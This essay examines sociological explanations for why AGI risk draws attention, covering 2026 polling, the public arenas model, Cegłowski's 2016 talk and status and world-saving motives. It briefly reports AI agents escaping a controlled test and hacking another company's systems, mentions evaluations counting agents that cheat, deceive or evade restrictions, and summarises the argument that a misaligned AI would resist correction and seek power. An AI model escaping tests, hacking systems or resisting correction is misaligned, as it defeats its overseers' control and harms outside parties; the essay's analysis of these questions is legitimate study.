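# Why AGI risk attracts attention: sociological explanations and their limits

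## Who worries about AGI, and what a sociological explanation claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AGI risk is the possibility that such a system, or a more capable successor, will cause a catastrophe, possibly as severe as human extinction. Since about 2000, a growing number of people have centred their work, giving or politics on this risk. Critics and sociologists have attributed their interest to factors other than the strength of the evidence: the pleasure of working on a hard problem, status, the wish to save the world, religious and utopian habits of thought, grants and salaries, and the interests of AI companies.

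Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the field's organisations and donors, use the term for an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task, which is a much more demanding standard. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined, so a worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown would count even if most people survived it. The AGI-risk discourse consists of the books, papers, forums, campaigns and news coverage that treat AGI as a possible catastrophe.

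### The argument and the people who have held it

The argument that AGI is dangerous goes roughly like this. Several companies are trying to build AGI and may succeed soon. Once AI systems can do AI research, progress could speed up and lead to superintelligence. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals line by line, so a system may end up with goals they did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more resources, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction and gather power. If it were much more capable than people, they might be unable to stop it, and they would not get a chance to try again.

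People dispute every step of this argument, including people who accept its conclusion. Campos and Schiff describe a lasting split in the field. The field's founders thought aligning AGI with human values was extremely hard, and they expected AI's abilities to jump suddenly at some point. A later group, around the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, expected gradual progress and thought the technical problems were easier to solve.

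The worry is about as old as the field of AI. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), which warned of "the dominance of the machine" as machines grew more efficient. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism, arguing that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Both men had scientific standing, but neither founded a movement, and the core of the argument was in print for some thirty years before it had an organised following. This delay is a reason to think that the argument alone does not explain why it gained one.

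The people who first took up AGI risk came from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Transhumanists argued about superintelligent machines on email lists through the 1990s. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer from this community, founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It at first aimed to speed up the development of AGI, then turned to its dangers in 2005. Also in 2005, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study existential risks, including AI. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew on more than a decade of exchanges with Yudkowsky's circle. As Campos and Schiff point out, only a minority of the people at either institute had a background in technical AI research. Critics have cited this as a reason to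 doubt the ideas ever since.

Two communities then carried the argument further. The rationalists gathered around Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong, where they tried to improve their reasoning and wrote at great length about AI. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, took its name in 2011. It brought in philosophers, donors and many ambitious graduates.

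The people who feared AGI and the people who set out to build it had close ties from the start. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, the first company with the stated aim of building AGI, to Peter Thiel, who became its first investor. Amodei and Christiano attended OpenAI's founding dinner in 2015, and both later led its safety team. Amodei then left to start a competitor, Anthropic.

In 2023 the argument about AGI risk became front-page news. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most honoured researchers in the field, left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI laboratories signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be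 a global priority". Its stated purpose was to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts already took them seriously.

### The public alarm of 2026

*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and that the heads of AI companies drew more attention to it by calling for a slowdown. By the end of the month, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About a week earlier, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 55% thought slower AI development would be a good thing, while 13% thought it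 would be bad.

The September surge seems to have been mainly a surge of attention, on top of a general unease that was already three years old. The longer poll series do not show a mass change of opinion. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, through June 2026. Quinnipiac found that opinion on whether AI does more harm than good hardly moved between March and September. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who saw a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39% in a month, which is within the poll's margin of error.

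Concern about extinction in particular did rise, but only among liberals. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports 61% and 44% for 2026. AI had improved by the same amount for everyone, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps party loyalties or the news each group follows.

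Most of the worried public also have a somewhat different concern from Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's. When Quinnipiac asked which troubled them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Theories about salaries or subcultures apply to the few thousand people who organised their lives around the subject. They don't explain why three-quarters of American adults are concerned about AI, since few of those adults are paid to be concerned or have spent time on LessWrong.

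### Attention, belief and truth

People arguing about AGI risk tend to treat three questions as one: why the subject gets attention, why particular people believe the danger is real, and whether it is real. The first is about what newspapers, parliaments and foundations have room for. The second is about individuals, who may hold a view for decades without an audience, as Good did. The third is about machines and the people who will try to control them. A sociologist can answer the first two without knowing much about AI, but not the third.

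Three resignations show how little the attention a warning gets can depend on whether it is true. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the posts in which safety-minded researchers announced they were leaving a leading AI laboratory. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days, though the warnings were much alike and others who had given them were more senior. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to data centres. American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in one survey were worried about their electricity rates, so a warning about AI companies reached people who were already angry with those companies.

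If that is right, it explains an audience a hundred times the size of Sharma's, but it has no bearing on the danger itself, since the price of electricity doesn't affect whether engineers can control a superintelligence. Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. He adds that a true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one.

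The example is imperfect. Reuters notes that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. That incident is relevant to the danger, so to the extent that people read Coxon because of it, they were responding to evidence. Attention can have both good and bad causes, and one has to examine each before concluding that a wave of interest is empty.

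The question of belief needs more care, because a person's reasons are among the causes of their beliefs. Rejecting a belief only because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, though some origins may still give grounds for doubt.

### The public arenas model

The standard sociological tool for explaining attention is the model in Hilgartner and Bosk's *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), which treats attention as a scarce resource for which many social problems compete at once. Older "natural history" accounts had each problem pass through a series of stages, from its first media coverage to its resolution or demise. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, compare the two approaches and describe the competitive one as a battle among problems and their proponents.

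The competition takes place in "public arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures, courts, foundations and professional societies. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity". A front page holds a handful of stories, and a committee has only so many days for hearings. Problems do better if they are dramatic and new, if they fit what people already care about, and if their advocates have good access to the arena. Drama wears off with repetition, so advocates have to keep renewing it. Attention in one arena can also bring attention in another, as when a news story prompts a hearing that makes more news. The result is a hierarchy in which a few problems become celebrities, a larger number survive because professionals and activists keep them going, and most stay on the margins (Geels and Penna 2015, in a passage reproduced on the web page *Celebrity status*).

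This list does not include the size of the harm, which matters only through how advocates can use it to draw attention. The problems that win attention can still be real. Climate scientists' warnings were already sound before the heat and drought of the American summer of 1988, but they drew little public notice until then.

Before ChatGPT, advocates of work on AGI risk mostly did not compete for public attention. The issue looks like a problem of middle rank in those years, kept alive by a small community on its own forums and in its own institutes, but its advocates had not really lost the public contest. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years in which researchers, executives and policymakers debated the issue among themselves and saw strategic reasons to leave the public out. Advocates did well in the arenas they entered. By 2020, most newspaper readers had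 never heard of AGI risk, but a major foundation backed work on it and the laboratories had safety teams.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the issue dramatic, because anyone could now talk to the technology in question. Within months, *The New York Times* reported on a chatbot that tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. By then, the advocates included prize-winning scientists and company heads, and the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement each drew a round of news coverage.

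Rivals contested this focus on existential risk, as the model would predict. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object that talk of saviours and existential threats leaves out the real questions of responsibility. At the British AI safety summit in November 2023, US Vice-President Kamala Harris asked whether it isn't also existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs. Wang, who recounts this, shows the same struggle over the meaning of "safety". In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the word covered discrimination and bias, while in a 2024 Californian bill it mainly concerned mass casualties and very large financial losses.

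The model fits this history well, but perhaps too easily, since almost any issue that wins attention can be explained afterwards by drama and good access. Its main difficulty with AGI risk is that the dramatic event, the release of ChatGPT, was also evidence that machines could do things many experts had not expected so soon. Hinton said in 2023 that he had thought general AI was decades away and had changed his mind. The timing of public concern alone therefore doesn't show whether people were responding to the spectacle or to the evidence.

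### What the explanations predict

The arenas model also doesn't explain why AGI risk had such devoted advocates twenty years before the public cared. Seven explanations are in circulation. Each is useful only if it implies something about who worries and when, so the table lists what each would lead us to expect. The last row covers the plain alternative, that people respond to evidence.

| Explanation | Who should worry most | When worry should grow |
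|---|---|---|
| Intellectual appeal and standing among peers | People who enjoy abstract puzzles, in circles that admire those who solve them | When admired people take up the subject |
| The appeal of a few people saving the world | People who want their own work to be decisive | While the field is small enough for one person to count |
| Habits of thought like those of religions that expect the end of the world | Members of close groups that await a total transformation | At any stage of the technology, with new dates when old ones pass |
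| Hopes for a technological utopia | People who first expected wonders from AI | After the hope, as its reverse side |
| Foundations and donors | Researchers and groups within reach of the money | After the grants begin |
| Paid careers | People whose jobs depend on the danger | After they take the job, and less once they leave it |
| The interests of AI companies | Executives and staff of the leading companies | Around fundraising, product launches and new laws |
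| The strength of the evidence | People who know the systems well, whatever their income or temperament | After advances in AI and after failures of control |

Much of the evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Grants, jobs, company valuations and the abilities of AI systems all grew together after 2022, so a rise in worry over those years fits nearly every explanation. The useful cases are people about whom the explanations make different predictions. Hinton gave up a post at Google to talk about the danger, the opposite of what an explanation based on salary would predict, although a famous scientist of 75 could afford to do so more easily than most.

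## Intellectual appeal and standing among peers

Critics who say that AGI risk appeals to clever people may mean that it is enjoyable to think about, which is an explanation from interest. The problem draws on philosophy, mathematics and computer science, has few settled answers, and newcomers can start on it without a laboratory. Critics may instead mean that people are drawn to it because their peers admire those who see the danger early or say striking things about it. This is an explanation from status, which here means the esteem of peers and excludes salaries and promotions.

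Interest and status usually go together, since a group tends to admire skill at whatever its members enjoy, but they lead to different behaviour when the audience changes. People motivated by interest will work on the problem without an audience, continue after it goes out of fashion, and drift towards its elegant parts even if the dull parts matter more. Those motivated by status will take it up after someone they admire has done so, and go quiet among people who laugh at it. I. J. Good seems to have been motivated by interest, since he published his argument about an intelligence explosion in 1965, when there was no group of admirers for him to impress.

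Interest explains why someone thinks about a problem, but not why they conclude that the danger is real. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex was popular with rationalists. His essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, names three arguments that he had never heard anyone refute coherently, including Bostrom's simulation argument, which concludes that we may well be living in a computer simulation. Yet Alexander had never met anyone who fully accepted any of the three and lived accordingly. Since a fascinating argument can occupy this community for years without changing what its members do with their lives, fascination alone can't explain why AGI risk did so for many of them.

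Intellectual interest better explains why the rationalists talked about AI so much more than about other dangers. A sceptic asked them about this in a forum post, *Why focus on AI?*, and suggested three reasons unrelated to how likely an AI catastrophe was. Little is known about AGI, so people can give opinions for longer before they feel ignorant. Outsiders tend not to believe in the danger, which gives members someone to argue with. And the more a group discusses a subject, the more it finds to say about it.

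One of the replies helps the sceptic's case. Its writer recalled that in several surveys, LessWrong users had rated engineered pandemics a more likely existential risk than AI. If that is right, what the group discussed didn't match its own estimates of probability, as one would expect if people talk about what they enjoy. But other writers gave practical reasons. Many people were already working on pandemics and climate change and very few on AI, and members who could program would have had to learn biology from scratch to help against a virus. Another writer compared AI to a bear on a hillside and the other dangers to a boulder, because a bear can change course when you step out of its way. For these reasons, a group that took no pleasure in the subject could have divided its attention the same way.

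### Cegłowski's talk

In a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave the fullest statement of the view that AGI risk is a trap for clever people. He published it on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), taking the main title from Bostrom's book.

Cegłowski begins with the assumptions he thinks Bostrom needs. Minds exist, and they arise from ordinary physics. Minds far more capable than ours are possible, and computers are still far from their physical limits. A machine mind would work at the speed of electronics and would want to improve itself whatever its goals were. He says that anyone who accepts all of this will end up predicting a runaway process and a disaster.

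Cegłowski then asks how to judge a persuasive argument for something strange. You can take the inside view and judge the claim by its arguments, or take the outside view and judge it by the record of similar claims and groups. He imagines people in funny robes coming to your door to announce that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. You question them for an hour, find no flaw in their case and come away convinced. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and all your experience suggests that they are a cult. He thinks most people would rightly trust that experience over the argument.

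He argues against AGI risk from both views. On the inside view, he says "intelligence" is too vague for anyone to know whether a machine could maximise it. He doubts intelligence brings power, because Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the country's emus in the 1930s. He also doubts it brings ambition, because the smartest person he had met was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. Finally, he expects a machine mind would have to grow up slowly among people, as children do.

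These arguments are amusing but not very strong. Hawking might have failed to control one cat, but people decide where most pet cats live and whether they may breed. The roommate example shows that an intelligent being can be idle, but the argument for danger only requires that some powerful system isn't. The objection about vague definitions is stronger, because forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that intelligence can keep growing, and in 2016 nobody could say with much confidence whether it would.

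He begins his outside-view argument by asking what kind of person the belief turns you into. He then charges AGI worriers with grandiosity and megalomania, compares their belief to a religion, and mocks the fantasy of lone heroes who save the world. The question is a fair one about a subculture, but it concerns the belief's effects rather than its truth, and a true belief can also make people insufferable. The visitors in robes are a different sort of example, because groups like theirs have so often been wrong that there is reason to doubt what they say.

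The outside view also depends heavily on which resemblances one picks, as Cegłowski's own opening example shows. In 1945, physicists preparing the first atomic test wondered whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. On the surface, they resembled AGI worriers: they were very clever people reasoning from theory towards an outlandish catastrophe, and they could not safely test the idea. Yet Cegłowski says their concern was legitimate and they were right to do the calculation. The difference, in his view, is that the laws of nuclear physics were simple and fairly well understood, while our understanding of minds is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about superintelligence, but also confident reassurance, since the alchemists could not have known which experiments were safe.

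Matthew Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), written for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, is a point-by-point reply. It follows the order of the talk, starting with the broader implications, then going through the inside-view arguments in detail, and ending with some remarks on how people conduct such discussions. A listener who had taken Cegłowski's outside view would have given little weight to even a perfect answer to the inside-view arguments, since taking that view means disregarding an argument's content.

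### How much of the "string theory" charge survives

Cegłowski calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers". String theory is the proposal in physics that particles are tiny vibrating strings, and critics complain that no feasible experiment could test most of it. He thinks AI risk is likewise fun to think about and completely out of reach of experiment with current technology. He says its theorists build "crystal palaces of thought" from first principles, then cut themselves off inside them.

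In 2016, the most impressive AI systems played Go or recognised objects in photographs, and nobody had a system of general ability to study. People who wanted to know how an AGI would behave mostly had to reason about how an ideal agent would behave. Some experiments had examined simple programs that exploited loopholes in their instructions, but drawing conclusions from them about the fate of humanity required a large extrapolation.

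By 2026 the subject included a large body of experimental work. Developers and outside testers give AI agents tasks in simulated offices and computer networks, and count how often the agents cheat, deceive or get round restrictions. The escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company disclosed in the summer of 2026, bears directly on one of Cegłowski's arguments. He had said that an AI would at first sit on a server, unable to act in the world, and would have to get what it wanted by talking to people. The incident showed that software on a server can also break into other computers. It doesn't show that the agents were seeking power, since an agent might break out of a test merely to finish its task, but it is the kind of observation that Cegłowski thought the field could not have.

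In the same talk, he also correctly observed that AI was succeeding by feeding huge amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks, and that the results were opaque. He found this reassuring because he thought it left a machine nothing to tinker with to improve itself. Opacity has since become one of the main reasons for worry, because developers can't easily check that a system has the goals they intended if they can't read those goals.

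Part of the charge still holds. Nobody can experiment on a system far more capable than people until one exists, so the step from today's failures to human extinction remains an extrapolation. Some of the older theory may also survive. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the two used to argue within their own framework. They expected a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, and they described an AI's values as a utility function, a score that the system assigns to every outcome and tries to maximize. According to the review, they try to adopt a broader framework in the book, closer to that of mainstream AI researchers, but still reason as if they were inside the old one.

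The change also offers a test of the interest explanation. If people had worried about AGI because they liked an abstract puzzle, we would expect them to lose interest when the work turned to patient testing, or to keep to the abstract part. Some of the original theorists did neither. In 2024 MIRI, which had spent years on mathematical questions about ideal agents, announced that it would put public advocacy and policy ahead of technical research. MIRI's *The Problem* calls on governments to halt development of the technology and says that human extinction is otherwise the default outcome. People who love a puzzle don't often ask governments to stop the work that makes it interesting. A critic could answer that the theorists were stuck and that campaigning gave them a way out. That may be part of it, but people who get stuck on something they merely enjoy normally move on to something else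 they enjoy.

### When to distrust an argument you cannot refute

Cegłowski's rule about the people in robes sounds anti-intellectual, because following it means rejecting a conclusion while admitting that you can't fault the argument. He took the idea partly from Alexander's essay. Alexander asked why so many people won't accept an argument they can't rebut, and concluded that most of them were right not to.

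As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewritten chronology of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other crank historians, who were about as convincing as Velikovsky but had incompatible theories. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, for example, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. At least some of these arguments had to be wrong, so his feeling of being convinced was worthless as evidence in that field. He decided to believe the professors of archaeology and stop listening to anyone else on the matter, a policy he calls "epistemic learned helplessness".

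Alexander defends it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a degree of belief in response to evidence. Applied to arguments, it comes to this:

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × (chance of so convincing an argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of so convincing an argument if it is false)

Suppose you think a strange claim has a 1 in 100 chance of being true, and then hear a convincing argument for it. If false claims in that field sound as convincing to you as true ones, your estimate should stay at 1 in 100. If true claims come with arguments this convincing three times as often as false ones, it should rise to about 3 in 100. To reach even odds, they would have to do so about 100 times as often. So an argument you cannot refute may deserve very little weight if you are bad at spotting flawed arguments on that subject.

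The essay also suggests why clever people might be the most vulnerable, as Cegłowski suspects. Most people learn early that a good talker can argue them into anything, and they protect themselves by refusing to believe anything that sounds weird. A very clever engineer may never have been misled by an argument above his level, so he never learns to do this. Alexander had heard about a study which found that terrorists were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, and that many were engineers, and he offers this as one possible reason. It is a conjecture, and he also offers a more flattering one, that very clever people may act on arguments more often because they are better at telling good ones from bad, so the habit does them less harm.

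A reader who finds first Yudkowsky and then Cegłowski convincing is in much the same position as Alexander was when reading cranks, and has good reason to distrust both impressions. That distrust applies to a funny and persuasive talk as much as to a book about superintelligence. Cegłowski, who describes himself as an incredibly persuadable person, says that he caricatures Bostrom's scenario to "vaccinate" his audience, but ridicule can work just as well against a true claim.

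What the helpless reader should believe then depends on expert opinion, which has changed. On ancient history, Alexander could defer to historians, who agreed. In 2016, a layperson who deferred to AI researchers would have found few prominent ones who gave extinction much thought. After the 2023 extinction statement, the same layperson would have found the profession divided, and deference could no longer justify dismissing the danger. Alexander takes AGI risk seriously. He says his helplessness is limited to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he trusts his own reason in most other cases. He is also glad that some people never develop this helplessness, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

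### Credit for outlandish ideas

Cegłowski charges that the field "incentivizes crazy". Among enthusiasts, he says, more outlandish ideas earn you more credit because they prove that you had the courage to follow a train of thought "all the way to the last station". This is plausible for a small group, since holding an opinion that outsiders laugh at, rather than one that everyone shares, shows your friends that you care more about the group's standards than the outsiders'.

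His only evidence for this is weak. He mentions Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who believes he will never die and who had worked at Google for several years. But Kurzweil is famous for his optimism about AI, and his reward came from a large company. Among people who fear AGI, those with more moderate views have done better by most worldly measures. Amodei, who expected gradual progress and more tractable problems, runs one of the leading AI companies. Yudkowsky, whose forecasts are much bleaker, has kept a devoted readership, so people with bleaker views may be more admired but have less power.

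Psychologists have studied a related but more general question, whether people who bring bad news seem cleverer. *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015) reports five online studies with American participants. In the first three, participants read pairs of texts about a product, supposedly by two different people, and chose the writer who seemed more competent. The texts in each pair gave nearly the same information except in one sentence. In the pair about a computer program, for instance, one writer warned that pressing control keys during installation might damage the hard disk. The other writer made a neutral remark in the first study and, in the second, complained that the manual was complex, a criticism that didn't involve danger. The three studies had 111, 129 and 128 participants, after excluding people who had answered too fast to have read the texts.

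| Product | What the other writer offered instead of a warning | Chose the writer who warned | Chose the other writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon trek | A neutral remark | 73.0% | 21.6% |
| Computer program | A neutral remark | 68.5% | 26.1% |
| Wildebeest stew | A neutral remark | 55.9% | 40.5% |
| Amazon trek | A negative remark | 71.3% | 24.8% |
| Computer program | A negative remark | 72.9% | 24.0% |
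| Wildebeest stew | A negative remark | 60.5% | 34.9% |
| Washing machine | A negative remark | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Nappies | A negative remark | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Seaside resort | A negative remark | 42.5% | 57.5% |

The nappy and resort texts were the exceptions, and Boyer and Parren had expected no effect there because readers in a pre-test saw little difference in danger between the two versions of each. Together with the second study, this suggests that danger, rather than negativity in general, impresses people. The result for the first stew text is less certain than it looks. Boyer and Parren compared it with a chance level of one-third because participants could also answer "don't know", but hardly anyone did. Compared with an even split, a result of 55.9% to 40.5% among 111 people could easily be due to chance.

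The last two studies found limits to this effect. In one, 69 participants read the texts one after the other and rated how useful each was. The text they read first scored about the same with a warning (5.4 out of 7) as without one (5.5), and a warning raised the score only when they had already read a text without one. In the other, 68 participants also judged honesty and pleasantness. They rated the writer who gave a warning as more competent but less pleasant, and overall no more honest.

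Boyer and Parren's studies involved situations very different from AGI. The participants were strangers judging product descriptions, and the dangers included a stew that turned bitter. Boyer and Parren deliberately used plausible warnings because many people would have rejected dramatic or outlandish ones, and AGI risk sounded outlandish for most of its history. The advantage also goes to anyone who gives a warning that others leave out, including those who warn about biased algorithms or surveillance, as Cegłowski did at the end of his talk. And the studies measured what listeners think of a speaker, so they don't show why the speaker spoke. Boyer and Parren do offer one speculation that is relevant to AGI. They suggest that because people seldom test claims about danger, someone who gives false warnings may keep the reputation gained from them. A warning about extinction would be an extreme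 case, since nobody would be alive to credit the people who gave it if it came true.

In 1983 the psychologist Teresa Amabile published "Brilliant but Cruel", two studies of how readers judge critics. According to the abstract, which the blog Barking Up The Wrong Tree reproduces in *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, she used excerpts from real book reviews and versions edited to change only how favourable they were. Readers thought the negative reviewers more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had rated the positive review better and more forceful. They also liked the negative reviewers less. Clive Thompson, in a magazine column quoted by The Dish (2014), describes 55 students who read two *New York Times* reviews by the same reviewer, with the name removed. Amabile told him that the students thought the author of the negative review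 was smarter "by a lot".

Amabile tested how people see those who harshly judge someone else's work. Both sides of the argument over AGI make such judgements, as Yudkowsky does of the AI companies' safety plans and Cegłowski does of Yudkowsky. The experiments therefore don't show that prophets of doom in particular seem brilliant, though people sometimes apply them that way on the ground that pessimism sounds deep. If anything, they fit a witty debunker at a conference better than a worried researcher. The impression of brilliance may also be mistaken. In *The Cynical Genius Illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2018) set out to debunk the related popular belief that cynical people are more competent.

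### Fear of being outranked

Another explanation based on status concerns how people rank relative to machines. People who are proud of their intelligence get much of their self-respect from it, and often their income too. A machine that was better at everything they are good at would take that away. According to this explanation, they sense this threat to their own status and mistake it for a threat to humanity's survival.

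People often read a remark by Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, as a claim about vanity. In a 2016 *New York Times* article, quoted by Boing Boing, she wrote that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men, and that perhaps for them the biggest threat was "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already face bias and marginalisation, she added, the threats had arrived. Taken literally, her claim is more about comfort than vanity. People at the top of society face few threats, so they have to imagine one, while others have more immediate problems. Cegłowski explains the fear as projection. He compares AI believers to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who shine torches inside their tent and mistake their own shadows for a monster. He thinks ambitious and manipulative people imagine a machine with the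 same traits.

Crawford was broadly right about who was talking about AGI risk in 2016, but the optimists were the same kind of people. Cegłowski quotes Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, telling President Obama that the people building the core of AI were mostly young white men, and that many of them hoped a general AI would spare them the messy business of politics and society. If the same social group produces both hope and fear about AGI, its social position doesn't explain the fear.

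The early history also fits poorly with the idea that people worry about AGI because they can't bear to be outranked. The transhumanists who first took up AGI risk had looked forward to minds greater than their own, and Yudkowsky's institute spent its first years trying to speed their arrival. Losing to a machine doesn't reliably make people fear machines, either. Garry Kasparov lost a very public chess match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and twenty years later he published a book urging people to work with intelligent machines.

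Wounded pride could also lead people to dismiss AGI risk. The easiest way to protect a high opinion of human intelligence is to deny that a machine could match it, and a critic could accuse the sceptics of doing this. Since wounded pride fits worry and dismissal equally well, it can't explain why a person ended up on one side. It may still motivate some individuals, and someone who knew them well might be able to tell, but there is little evidence that it explains the AGI-risk discourse as a whole.

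### When the worry was embarrassing

Any explanation based on status has to account for the years when publicly worrying about AGI lowered a researcher's standing. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu and one of the best-known people in machine learning, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The next year Cegłowski warned an audience of programmers, whom he could expect to laugh along, against becoming an "AI weenie". He put the word "study" in scare quotes when he spoke of the field, and complained that the self-professed rationalists were the craziest people in his industry.

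This is evidence of ridicule, but it is harder to show how much harm the ridicule did. Researchers who kept quiet about their worries to protect their careers left no record of it, and those who failed to get a post could seldom have proved why. The harm was probably greatest for young academics in machine learning, whose prospects depended on what people like Ng thought of them. It was smaller for established professors, and smaller still for people outside universities.

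The embarrassment later faded. In July 2018 Alexander wrote in *The Craft And The Codex* that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, had "grown into a developing scientific field". He was a sympathetic observer, and many machine learning researchers would have disagreed with him at the time. After 2023 his claim was harder to dispute. MIRI notes that US senators held a forum on "doomsday scenarios", and that the UN Secretary-General acknowledged that much of the research community was calling AI an existential threat.

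A status motive can explain some people in this history much better than others, because esteem always comes from a particular audience. Ridicule from computer scientists matters little to someone who doesn't need their approval. Yudkowsky had no degree and no academic post to lose, and he had admiring readers on LessWrong. For him and his early followers, esteem within the group could easily outweigh contempt outside it. Esteem can have a selection effect without changing anyone's mind, because a group that admires people for warning about AI will make those who already believe in the danger more visible to outsiders. An inducement effect, in which the prospect of admiration changes what a person believes or says, is harder to establish, and the order of events seldom shows whether it occurred.

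It is also reasonable to suspect that status attracted some of those who took up the subject after 2023, when a researcher could warn of extinction alongside Nobel laureates and company heads. But the evidence grew stronger over the same years, so these newcomers may have been influenced by either their peers or the results. One way to tell would be to see who stops discussing the subject if it becomes embarrassing again.

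The explanation is weakest for academics who spoke up when their own departments still treated the subject as a joke, because they stood to gain more by staying quiet. It also does not easily explain Hinton, who by 2023 had won most of the honours in computer science and who risked some of his colleagues' respect by speaking out. The early academics could have been motivated by the fame that can come from giving an unpopular warning and being proved right, but only if they already thought there was a fair chance that the warning was true.

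## The appeal of a few people saving the world

Some critics think AGI risk attracts people by making them feel important, because believing in it gives a small group responsibility for everyone at a special moment in history. Cegłowski mocked such heroes in his 2016 talk. This explanation differs from those based on status and interest, since someone could treasure the role without telling anybody about it or enjoying the technical problem.

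The role of saving the world has four parts: the stakes are huge, there is little time, few people understand the danger, and one's own actions may decide the outcome. Many causes offer only some of these. Climate activists believe that the stakes are huge and time is short, but thousands of scientists and most governments share their understanding, and few activists expect their own actions to decide the outcome. If people are attracted by the combination of all four, AGI risk should have appealed to them most when hardly anyone had heard of it, and less as more people took it up.

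### The role in believers' own writing

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. Some writers on AI describe a much shorter period. In a blog post on debates about AGI safety, the AI researcher Joshua Achiam describes a view on which everything people do in a "tightly-focused window of time" has immense consequences. On this view, they save all future life and joy if they get it right, and "all is lost" if they get it wrong. He contrasts this with the view that AGI's effects are like statistical mechanics, the branch of physics in which the movements of individual molecules average out.

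The idea that few people understand the risk appears in *The case for reducing existential risks*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity close to effective altruism. The article argues that survival should be civilisation's first priority, and that people seldom discuss this partly because many "don't yet appreciate the change in situation".

The best-known statement of the decisive role comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015 that retells the story with Harry as a scientific prodigy. In chapter 75, Harry tells Hermione that reporting a bully to a teacher doesn't end her duty to the victim. He calls his own standard "heroic responsibility", under which "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He doesn't accept as an excuse that you followed the rules, that someone else was in charge or that you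 tried your best. LessWrong's *Heroic responsibility* defines the term as responsibility for getting the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it on to others.

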